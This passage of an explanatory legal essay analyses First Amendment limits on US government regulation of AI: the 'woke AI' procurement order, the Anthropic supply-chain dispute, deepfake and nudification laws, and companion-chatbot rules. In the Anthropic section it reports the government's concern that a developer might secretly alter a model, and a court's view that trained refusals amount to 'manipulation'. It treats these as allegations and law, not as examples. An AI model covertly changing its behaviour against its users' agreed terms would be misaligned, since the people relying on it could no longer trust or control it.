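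The order's results have been modest. According to Cooper and colleagues, the Commerce Department had not published its list by 29 April, seven weeks after the deadline. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* calls the intervention in xAI's case the administration's first move in court to limit state regulation of AI, although the Justice Department's announcement did not mention the new task force. In March the White House asked Congress for a single national law, warning that AI must not become a way for government to "dictate right and wrong-think". Weiser has doubts about SB 24-205, but he has said he will challenge the order if the administration uses it to withhold federal money from Colorado.

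In July the administration made another proposal against state AI laws it considers ideological. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reports that the administration specifically mentioned Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had repealed two months earlier.

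## The federal "woke AI" order and the government as a customer

On 23 July 2025, months before his administration challenged a state's AI law, President Trump tried to influence the politics of AI models through government purchasing. He signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. A law that demanded this of every model on the market would resemble the neutrality clause of the imaginary AI Responsibility Act. The government has far more freedom to make such demands as a customer than as a regulator, but that freedom has limits, which Anthropic's lawsuits against the Defense Department have tested.

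### The two principles

In the preamble to *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump complains about three unnamed AI models. One changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings when asked for pictures of them. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for people of other races. A third asserted that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

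The order sets two "Unbiased AI Principles" for the models that agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It also bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily find out about them.

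The second principle is weaker than it sounds, because a developer can keep its ideological judgements if it discloses them. The order directs the White House budget office to let vendors comply by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or test results. The principle is also less neutral than its wording suggests. DEI is its only example of a dogma, and Trump's definition of DEI includes the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. If a model summarises research on discrimination in hiring, one official could decide that it is reporting findings and another that it is promoting a dogma.

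If this were a regulation, it would be viewpoint-based on its face. Trump acknowledged the difference between regulating AI and buying it, writing that the government "should be hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace".

### From order to contract

The budget office published its guidance on 11 December 2025, three weeks late and on the same day as Trump's order against state AI laws. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) repeats the two principles of the "woke AI" order but leaves out the words "such as DEI". This makes the guidance more even-handed than the "woke AI" order, but it cannot amend that order, and agencies must follow both.

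Every new contract for a language model must now include terms on complying with the principles. Before buying, an agency must ask the vendor for four things:

- its acceptable-use policy;
- a model, system or data card, which summarises how the developer trained and tested the model;
- guides for users;
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles.

An agency that wants more can ask about system prompts, the kinds of output that filters block, and the results of political-bias tests, such as those that use matching pairs of prompts on political topics. It can also ask whether the developer changed the model to comply with any non-federal government's rules, such as Colorado's. But it should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as the model's weights.

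A vendor that breaks the terms gets a reasonable period to fix the problem. If it doesn't, the agency can cancel the contract and charge the vendor for the cost of removing the model. Vought also tells agencies to label the requirements "material" to payment. The label matters because, under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false statement material to payment can owe three times the government's losses.

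The guidance does not apply to national security systems, though Vought encourages agencies to follow it there too. It expires after two years unless the budget office extends it. Hickok (2026) criticises it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. That criticism is fair if the goal is to find biased models, but self-evaluation has an advantage for free speech because no official has to decide which answers are neutral until an agency wants to reject a vendor or cancel a contract.

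A second set of contract terms would have affected safeguards more than politics. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other agencies, drafted a clause called *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). According to the *Coalition Comment on Proposed GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), the clause would have given the government a licence to use a contractor's AI for "any lawful government purpose" and prohibited the AI from refusing a task because of the contractor's policies. Read literally, this prohibition would apply even to a policy against helping anyone design a pathogen.

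GSA published a milder version of the clause in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the agency pulled back from the sweeping licence, capped the vendor's liability for removal costs and required written notice before a termination for cause. The clause was still a proposal on 3 August, when the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade association, submitted its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026).

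### Where a customer's freedom ends

An agency that buys a chatbot to answer questions about tax forms can require that it never give an opinion on tax rates. The agency is choosing a tool for its own work, and a developer that dislikes the terms can refuse them and sell to everyone else, a choice it doesn't have with a regulator. The Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to subsidies in *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), when it let the government fund family-planning clinics on the condition that the funded projects did not counsel patients to have abortions. Clinic staff could still say what they liked outside those projects.

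The Court found a limit in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013). Congress had offered money to groups fighting HIV/AIDS abroad, but only if they adopted a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some groups feared that this would alienate the sex workers they served. The Court struck down the condition by six votes to two. Chief Justice Roberts distinguished conditions that define what the government is paying for from conditions that use the money to control speech outside the funded programme. The condition did the latter, because an organisation could not profess the government's belief while spending its grant and then contradict that belief in its other work. Justice Scalia replied in dissent that the government may choose partners who share its goals, just as it may decline to hire opponents of a programme to run it.

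The word "developed" makes Trump's order most vulnerable to a challenge under *Alliance for Open Society*. Agencies may buy only models *developed* in accordance with the order's principles, but a developer often sells versions of one model to everybody, so the condition could also affect what it sells to others. If an agency accepts a government edition with its own system prompt, the condition covers only what the government is buying. Vought's guidance suggests that such an edition could be enough, because it lists customisable instructions among the features an agency may ask about. If an official rejected a neutral government edition because the public chatbot was still "woke", the developer would have a good claim under that case.

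In an intermediate case, a company might decide that keeping two editions of its model costs too much and change the model for everyone. The government would call that a business decision. A court would probably agree, though the public would get the same model as if the government had ordered the change.

A second limit concerns retaliation. Keen Umbehr hauled rubbish for a county in Kansas and often criticised its commissioners, who ended his contract. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from losing their contracts because of their speech. The protection is not absolute, because courts weigh the contractor's speech against the government's interests, using the test for public employees from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968).

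The third limit is on government pressure through other companies. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the NRA alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, had pressured insurers to stop doing business with it. The NRA said she told executives of the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook other violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously held that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. Vullo could criticise the NRA and enforce insurance law, but she could not use her power over insurers to punish the NRA's advocacy.

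### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. In July 2025 it gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, recounts what followed.

Anthropic allowed the department to do more with Claude than ordinary customers could, including some offensive cyber operations. Its usage policy still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see the department's prompts.

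In autumn 2025 the department asked for permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not those two, and both sides began to argue in public as well as by email. On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

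Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and directed every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes.

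The dispute was about what the military could do with Claude, not the political balance of Claude's answers. Although Trump used the word "woke", it did not concern the "woke AI" order.

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, could review one of the designations, and that court generally could not be the first to hear the rest of the case (Dorf on Law, *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?*, 2026). Anthropic made the same free-speech claim in both courts. To win, it had to show that its speech was protected, that the government had taken a serious step against it, and that the speech was a cause of that step. Calvert's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* (2026) describes the alleged punishment as being for "publicly expressing—and sticking to" the company's concerns. Expressing a concern is speech,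 but sticking to it in a negotiation may be only a refusal to sign, and much of the litigation has been about which of the two angered the government.

### Two courts on the cause of the punishment

Lin blocked the government's actions on 26 March, calling them "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", as quoted in the forum post *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on the merits of its speech claim.

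Her best evidence came from the department itself. Its whole analysis of the supply-chain risk was a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The department had granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance during the two years the usage limits had been in place. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which he would be unlikely to tell a company he suspected of sabotage.

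The government answered that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had quietly refused the contract term. Lin did not believe this. In another filing, the government had said it worried that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract allowed, and Lin inferred that accepting the term would not have prevented the government's action. Her inference is reasonable but not the only one possible, since the refusal itself may have convinced officials that Anthropic would put its own judgement first.

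The D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation before it, and on 25 September it ruled against Anthropic, two to one. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the free-speech part of Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion. Katsas accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that its exclusion was a serious penalty, but he found no causal connection between the two. The department had kept buying from Anthropic even though the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and it kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons. It acted only after he rejected the contract term. Katsas thought Hegseth's insults about "virtue-signaling" were a poor guide to whether his action was legal, and that Hegseth's post was mainly about access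 to Claude.

The timing doesn't show whether the government was punishing Amodei's refusal to sign or his public criticism, because his statement of 26 February contained both. The scope of the punishment is better evidence. A refusal to sign explains why the department would stop using Claude, and perhaps why it would keep Claude out of its contractors' military work. It does not explain why the Federal Housing Finance Agency also had to stop using Claude, or why a company that sells boots to the army could not use it for bookkeeping. Lin's case included those wider measures, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the exclusion from the department's supply chain.

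This difference also affects how much freedom the government has as a customer. Lin held that the *Pickering* test did not apply because the government had used its sovereign power, not its power over its contracts. It had barred Anthropic from all federal work, told private companies to shun it, and made a public example of it to deter others. The government's lawyers conceded that *Pickering* does not cover actions beyond keeping or ending a contract, and Lin added that Anthropic would win even under that test. Hegseth's order to contractors resembles what the NRA accused Vullo of doing, and Lin cited *Vullo* to reject the argument that a dispute over business relationships cannot involve speech.

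The Justice Department tried to narrow the order in court. It said contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Defense Department, according to the legal update *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. That position was much more defensible than the one Hegseth had announced.

The results of the two rulings are therefore easier to reconcile than their reasoning. Lin also found that one of the formal designations was retaliatory, while Katsas upheld the other, although both designations drew on Michael's memo. If the full D.C. Circuit or the Supreme Court takes up the speech claim, it will have to decide how much weight to give an official's stated reasons when one is lawful and another is not.

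### When training counts as manipulation

The D.C. Circuit's reading of the supply-chain statute may matter more to AI safety than its free-speech ruling. Lin set aside a designation made under a law that concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system. The D.C. Circuit considered a broader law, passed in 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog's summary of the opinion, reports that the majority read this law to cover any person who might "manipulate" a product to deny its function, even with good motives.

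Anthropic said it had no remote switch that could turn Claude off. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department will need new versions. This is true of every developer. Training a model to refuse help with nerve agents also denies some of its functions, so on this reading an ordinary safeguard could be grounds for exclusion if the department objected to it strongly enough.

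Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the words around "manipulate" in the statute, such as "sabotage", showed that Congress meant deceptive and subversive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of its own restrictions. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. She would have decided the case on the statute, so she did not address the First Amendment question.

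Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse based this prediction on the full court's reversal of pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

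For now, the department can keep Claude out of its supply chain under the 2018 law. Lin's ruling removes the other designation and the order to contractors. It also stops agencies from carrying out Trump's directive, but it does not require any agency to buy Claude.

### Whether the disputed limits were safeguards

A safeguard is meant to stop a model from causing or enabling serious harm, and both of Anthropic's limits fit that description. But Amodei gave the department different kinds of reasons for the two limits. He said Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. That is a judgement about what a product can safely do, like a manufacturer's warning not to use a ladder as a bridge.

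His argument about surveillance was also partly technical, since Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But he mainly argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. That is an opinion about how much power a government should have over its citizens. Many people hold it without knowing anything about language models, and many others reject it.

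If Claude never made mistakes, the case for the limit on weapons would be much weaker, though some people would still object to letting any machine decide whom to kill. The case for the limit on surveillance would be stronger, because a government could watch more people with a more capable model. So the weapons limit was mostly a safeguard, while the surveillance limit was a safeguard that rested on a political commitment. Anthropic was open about this, telling the court that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values".

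The retaliation claim does not depend on this classification, because the First Amendment protects a company's public arguments about engineering as well as politics. The classification would matter more if the government tried to force Anthropic to remove the limits, as Hegseth suggested it might under the Defense Production Act. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae in Support of Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), which the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Cato Institute joined, argues that Claude's safeguards are protected design choices. That argument fits a rule trained into Claude better than a contract clause, which restricts the customer's conduct without changing the model's outputs. Lin did not decide Anthropic's claims of content and viewpoint discrimination, so neither court's ruling establishes that a safeguard is speech.

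The argument also has the awkward consequence that, if a developer's safeguards are protected expression, the developer is protected from a state that wants more safeguards as well as from a defence secretary who wants fewer.

### The Missouri letters

Officials can also pressure developers without buying anything or passing a law. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI about their chatbots. Someone had asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism, and Bailey complained that three had put Trump last and one had refused to rank the presidents. He suggested that the companies might be deceiving consumers and might not deserve the protection of Section 230, and he asked for internal records on how they shaped their chatbots' answers.

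Bailey's complaint is weak as a consumer-protection claim. A ranking of presidents is an opinion, and people who agreed on every president's record would still disagree about how to weigh speeches against policies. Bailey objected to the answers themselves, not to a misleading advertisement, and under *Moody* the government may not regulate speech in order to correct a private speaker's balance of opinion.

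*Vullo* is relevant because Bailey sent letters rather than orders. To decide whether an official's message is a threat, courts look at its wording and tone, whether the official has power over the recipient, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether the message mentions adverse consequences. Bailey could investigate the companies and sue them under Missouri's consumer protection law, and he linked their answers to a possible loss of legal immunity. An attorney general does have to ask questions before he knows whether anyone has broken the law, as Bailey's defenders could point out, but that does not protect every inquiry. In 2025 the D.C. Circuit upheld an order blocking Texas's attorney general from investigating Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog, because the investigation was probably retaliation for its reporting.

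The developers' position would be weaker if chatbot answers did not count as anyone's speech, since *Vullo* protects people from punishment for their own expression. Informal pressure also works best when nobody challenges it in court. A company could decide that making its chatbot decline to rank presidents is cheaper than a lawsuit, and its users would not know why the answer had changed.

### Political-bias audits for models on the open market

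Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft AI bill, released in March 2026 as the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, would go beyond federal purchasing. It would require regular checks of high-risk AI systems for bias, including discrimination based on political affiliation.

Vought's guidance lets an agency ask for something similar, the results of a vendor's own political-bias tests, but a developer that objects can keep its results private and lose the agency as a customer. To defeat the request in court, it would probably have to show that the agency was reaching beyond the contract or retaliating against the developer. Under a law like Blackburn's, a developer could avoid the audit only by leaving the market, so it could challenge the audit directly.

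The rule's chances in court would depend on what the auditors measured. If they checked whether a lending model turned down registered Republicans more often than Democrats with the same finances, the rule would regulate the treatment of borrowers. It would resemble Colorado's original law as applied to a hiring score, and a court might well uphold it. But auditors who checked whether a chatbot wrote a more favorable poem about one senator than about another would need a standard for how favorable such a poem should be. Requiring retraining until the model met that standard would be the enforced balance that the *Moody* majority rejected.

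A milder law could require a developer only to publish the results. The state would argue that the results are factual enough for *Zauderer* review. Anyone can repeat the test and check how often a chatbot refuses to write a poem about each candidate. But calling the chatbot "biased" because of those refusals is a judgement, since the requests may have differed in ways that justified different answers. A developer would have a strong objection to publishing that judgement about itself.

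## Deepfake, nudification and companion-chatbot laws

Someone who objects to political mandates for AI may still want laws against faking a candidate's voice, making a fake nude picture of a classmate or selling a chatbot that encourages a teenager to hurt himself. States have passed laws against all of these and defended them as protection from harm. But each law prevents the harm by restricting the content of recordings, pictures or chatbot replies, and courts have not treated such laws more leniently even when legislatures called them safety measures.

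### When talk counts as treatment

The U.S. Supreme Court considered a label of this kind in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). In 2019 Colorado barred licensed counsellors from giving minors "conversion therapy", defined as any practice that attempts to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity. The state cited evidence linking it to depression and suicide attempts. Kaley Chiles, the counsellor who challenged the law, only talks to her clients. Two lower courts held that the law regulated professional conduct and burdened her speech only incidentally, so they asked only whether it was rational. The Supreme Court reversed by eight votes to one.

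Justice Gorsuch's majority opinion held that talk does not become conduct just because a state calls it treatment. A law burdens speech incidentally if the speech is closely tied to a separate illegal act, or if the state restricts expressive conduct for reasons unrelated to its message, as in *O'Brien*. Neither was true of Colorado's law as applied to Chiles. The law also favored one viewpoint, because she could support a client's gender transition but could not try to help a client become comfortable with his sex. The Court sent the case back for strict scrutiny and, according to SCOTUSblog, strongly hinted that the ban would fail.

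The holding does not cover the ban on physical techniques, which Chiles did not challenge, and the majority distinguished malpractice suits, in which a patient must prove that a breach of duty caused an injury. That distinction helps plaintiffs like Megan Garcia, who sue over a particular death. Justice Kagan wrote in her concurrence that a viewpoint-neutral law would raise "a different and more difficult question", according to the law firm Haynes Boone. Justice Jackson, the only dissenter, thought the decision undermined the states' long-standing power to regulate medicine.

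A state trying to keep chatbots from acting as therapists could therefore punish a company for falsely advertising its chatbot as a licensed professional. It could not avoid First Amendment review by classifying the chatbot's replies as treatment. Its best remaining argument would be that a chatbot, unlike Chiles, is not a person. That argument depends on the unsettled question of whether a chatbot's output is speech.

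### Obscenity, defamation and fraud

Governments may restrict a few kinds of speech because of their content without facing strict scrutiny. The Supreme Court keeps the list short. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), it refused to add videos of animal cruelty, although it did not doubt that the cruelty was harmful.

Obscenity is one of the categories of speech that the First Amendment does not protect. Under *Miller v. California* (1973), a work is obscene only if the average person, applying community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient interest in sex; it depicts, in a patently offensive way, sexual conduct that state law specifically defines; and, as a whole, it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Nudity alone does not make a work obscene.

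Defamation requires a false statement of fact that damages a particular person's reputation, and some fault by whoever made it. Fraud requires a knowing lie about something important, told to make someone rely on it, and a victim who relies on it and suffers a loss. The First Amendment usually protects a lie that lacks these other elements. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about receiving military medals.

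A deepfake can fall into any of these categories, but a law against deepfakes qualifies for an exception only if its definition closely matches that exception.

### California's election-deepfake laws

In July 2024 the political satirist Christopher Kohls posted a mock advertisement, labelled as parody, in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice described her as "the ultimate diversity hire". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, denounced the video, and on 17 September he signed two laws against election deepfakes. Kohls sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a history of the case by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. John Mendez, a federal trial judge in Sacramento, struck down both laws in August 2025, each on different grounds.

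The first law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove deceptive election content within 72 hours of a report. Mendez's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) blocked the law under Section 230, the liability shield for websites. He gave no opinion on the free-speech arguments, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*. The ruling is therefore little use to an AI developer, whose model makes the video rather than hosting it. California appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and the two sides filed their main briefs between January and March 2026.

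The second law, AB 2839, applied to the people who made and shared the content, and a court struck it down on First Amendment grounds in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025). It covered audio and video that would falsely appear authentic to a reasonable person. It prohibited fakes that showed a candidate doing or saying something that never happened and were "reasonably likely" to harm the candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. It also covered fakes of voting machines, ballots and election officials that were likely to undermine confidence in an election result.

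Mendez held that AB 2839 was content-based because it singled out elections as a topic. He also found it viewpoint-based because it banned fakes that made a candidate look foolish but not fakes that made her look heroic. This second finding is debatable, since defamation law also gives a remedy only for damaging falsehoods, and courts do not regard it as biased against criticism. But AB 2839 would have faced strict scrutiny even without that finding, because it restricted political speech by topic.

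California argued that AB 2839 resembled the exceptions for defamation and fraud, but Mendez said it lacked their limits. A defamation plaintiff must be the person whose reputation suffered, whereas AB 2839 let anyone who received a deepfake sue over it. Harm to "electoral prospects" is also much vaguer than harm to a reputation. And unlike in a fraud case, the state did not have to show that any voter had relied on the fake or lost anything.

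Under strict scrutiny, Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in honest elections. Before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice had encouraged people not to vote. But Mendez thought the state could have passed a narrower law. The law could have covered only false statements about when, where or how to vote, or only fakes that interfered with or intimidated voters. It could also have allowed only candidates harmed by unprotected falsehoods to sue.

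He added that California had not shown that fact-checking would fail, and cited evidence from the plaintiffs' expert about X's Community Notes and Grok. This argument is the least convincing part of the opinion, since a correction does little good if it reaches voters after the election. The law's breadth was reason enough to strike it down.

AB 2839 allowed satire if it carried a label disclosing the manipulation. The required label was so large that it would have filled the screen in many of the plaintiffs' videos, and Mendez wrote that it "would kill the joke". He also found the law too vague to follow. A fake video of a candidate calling for open borders might please her supporters and repel everyone else, so nobody could know in advance whether it would harm her. At the hearing, the state's lawyer would not say whether the law applied to Kohls's video of Harris.

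California argued that *Moody* required the court to weigh the law's valid applications against its invalid ones. Mendez replied that a law that discriminates by viewpoint does so every time the state applies it, so valid applications could not save it. A developer challenging a political neutrality rule could use the same reasoning to avoid the long factual inquiry that NetChoice had to undertake, if it persuaded the court that the rule was viewpoint-based.

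The injunction against AB 2839 protects only the plaintiffs named in the case. Minnesota's older law against deepfakes meant to influence elections remains in force. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, refused to block the law in February 2026 because a state legislator who challenged it had waited 16 months before asking for an injunction. The refusal was based on that delay and was not an approval of the law.

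### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

In February 2026, three women told Minnesota legislators that a man they trusted had used AI to turn ordinary photographs of them and dozens of other women into pornography. The legislature passed a ban on "nudification" tools with one vote against it. The *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, describes the law and the state's defence of it.

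This law defines nudifying as altering or generating an image of an identifiable person to show an intimate part that the original did not show, so realistically that a reasonable person would believe it is that person's. Companies may not let people access, download or use technology that does this. The law does not apply to work that depends substantially on a human creator's skill, such as ordinary photo editing. Penalties run up to $500,000, and victims can sue.

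xAI, whose Grok Imagine tool makes and edits pictures, challenged the law in late July 2026. It complained that a business whose users made 100,000 of these images could owe $50 billion, according to TechSpot. xAI accepts that the state has a legitimate interest in stopping people from spreading fake nudes without consent. Its main claim is that the law is overbroad, which means that it prohibits a substantial amount of protected speech along with speech the state may forbid. It makes five objections:

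- The law covers pictures that contain no nudity, because Minnesota's definition of intimate parts includes the inner thigh, buttocks and breast. It might therefore prohibit pictures of shirtless men or people in swimwear.
- It has no exceptions for politics, news, art, medicine or education.
- It applies even if the person in the picture consents.
- It applies even if the user never shows the picture to anyone.
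- A company is liable even if it forbids nudification and tries to prevent it.

The state first argues that xAI has no speech at stake, because it only provides a tool that other people use to make pictures. The state adds that xAI cannot assert its users' rights either, because the company bans users who nudify people and has sued some of them. The second argument is good as applied to those users, but a satirist who wants a picture of a shirtless senator shares xAI's interest in defeating the law. Judge Conway also let Character Technologies assert its users' rights in a similar position.

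The state also argues that only intermediate scrutiny applies, because the law regulates what a tool can do regardless of the ideas in its pictures. It compares Grok Imagine to software that breaks the locks on DVDs, which courts have let Congress restrict because of what the software does. The comparison is only partly convincing, because the DVD software works the same way whatever film is on the disc, but nobody can tell whether Grok has nudified a photograph without looking at the new picture. Still, the law does not favour any opinion, since it treats a fake nude of a Democrat the same as one of a Republican or anyone else.

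On overbreadth, the state replies that its law excludes parody because the picture has to be realistic enough to deceive. That requirement protects cartoonish pictures but not deadpan satire. In *Kohls*, Mendez found that ordinary people had mistaken the plaintiffs' jokes for real recordings. The state also says that a satirist can use Photoshop and a consenting adult can take a nude photograph. The state is right about the photograph, but limiting satirists to slower tools still restricts satire, and a skilled editor's fake could hurt its victim as much as one made with Grok.

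The state's best argument is that laws against sharing fake nudes apply too late, because the victim suffers an injury to her dignity as soon as the tool produces the picture. More than half of victims also never learn who made it. xAI's figures support the state's argument. The company made more than 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in 2026 alone.

Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, thinks nudification apps are harmful but Minnesota's law against them is plainly unconstitutional. He compares it with the state's older ban on sharing private sexual images, which the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld in 2020. That ban applied only to people who intentionally shared an image without consent, when they knew or should have known that the person in it expected privacy. It also had seven exemptions, including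 ones for medicine, science and matters of public interest. The nudification law has no intent requirement, no exception for consent and no comparable list of exemptions.

In the 2020 case, *Minnesota v. Casillas*, the court refused to recognise sexual images shared without consent as a new unprotected category and upheld the ban because it passed strict scrutiny, as the passages Masnick quotes show. The state's memorandum wrongly cites the case as showing that such images have no constitutional protection. The state's claim about child pornography has a similar problem. The Supreme Court removed protection from child pornography in 1982 largely because making it involves abusing a child, but a tool can nudify a school photograph without anyone touching the child. In 2014 the Eighth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a prosecution over a picture that put a real girl's face on an adult's body,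 and upheld the conviction.

Minnesota can very probably punish people for making such pictures of children and for sharing fake nudes of adults, though in some of these cases it may have to show that its law is narrow. These applications of the law still help the state in court, because xAI brought a facial challenge and has given examples of harmless pictures without estimating how common they are.

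No court has ruled on these arguments. On 4 September Judge Donovan Frank refused a preliminary injunction because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) notes that he did not decide the First Amendment question. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold while xAI appeals, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The one-sentence order gave no reasons (Bot Mutiny, *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals*, 2026). Judges usually consider who is likely to win before granting such an order, so it is mildly good news for xAI, but it is unclear which objection persuaded them.

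### Protecting minors: the Texas age-check law

States have more power to restrict speech when the audience is young. In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), the Supreme Court let states ban the sale of sexual material to minors even if adults have a right to buy it. The Court applied that power to the internet in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), upholding a Texas law that required websites to check that visitors were adults if more than a third of the site's content was sexual material harmful to minors. That category roughly covers material that would be obscene for children under the *Miller* test.

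The Texas law made adults prove their age to see speech that the First Amendment protects for them. A trial court applied strict scrutiny and blocked it, while the Fifth Circuit applied only rational-basis review. The Supreme Court upheld the law 6–3 under intermediate scrutiny. Justice Thomas reasoned that the power to keep such speech from minors includes the power to require proof of age, so the burden on adults was only incidental. Justice Kagan argued in dissent that strict scrutiny applies whenever a law burdens adults' access to protected speech because of its content, although she thought the Texas law might survive it.

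*Paxton* applies to sexual material, not to everything a state considers bad for children. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors because states have traditionally kept sexual material from children, but not violent stories. A legislature could use *Paxton* to defend age checks on a pornographic chatbot, but not a ban on chatbots that discuss war or abortion with teenagers.

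### California's companion-chatbot law

California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. As enacted, it covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, but not customer-service bots or most voice assistants. It imposes three main kinds of duty on operators of the chatbots it covers.

The first is disclosure. If a reasonable person might think the chatbot was human, the operator must make clear that it is AI. This requirement is easier to defend than AB 2839's parody label because the disclosure states a fact about the product, applies only where there is a risk of confusion, and does not have to fill the screen. A company might object that a reminder spoils the fiction for an adult who knows he is talking to a made-up character, but in that case there would often be no risk of confusion, so the law would not require disclosure.

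An operator's second duty is to have a protocol for preventing its chatbot from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm, and to publish details of it. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The referral is not a great burden, because it adds information without restricting the rest of the conversation. The duty to prevent "content" is riskier because, if read broadly, it could stop a chatbot from discussing *Hamlet* or from giving an adult the arguments for assisted dying, which is a political question.

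Minnesota's highest court dealt with a similar problem in *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), in which a former nurse had posed online as a suicidal young woman and urged strangers to kill themselves. The court held that the state could punish him for assisting a suicide, including with words, but struck down the parts of the law against "encouraging" and "advising" suicide because they could apply to people who merely expressed support for it. If a court applied that distinction to SB 243, California could require operators to stop chatbots from giving a suicidal user instructions, but it would have more trouble requiring them to block general discussion of suicide. *Chiles* supports the same conclusion, because a rule that allowed arguments against assisted dying but forbade arguments for it would be viewpoint-based.

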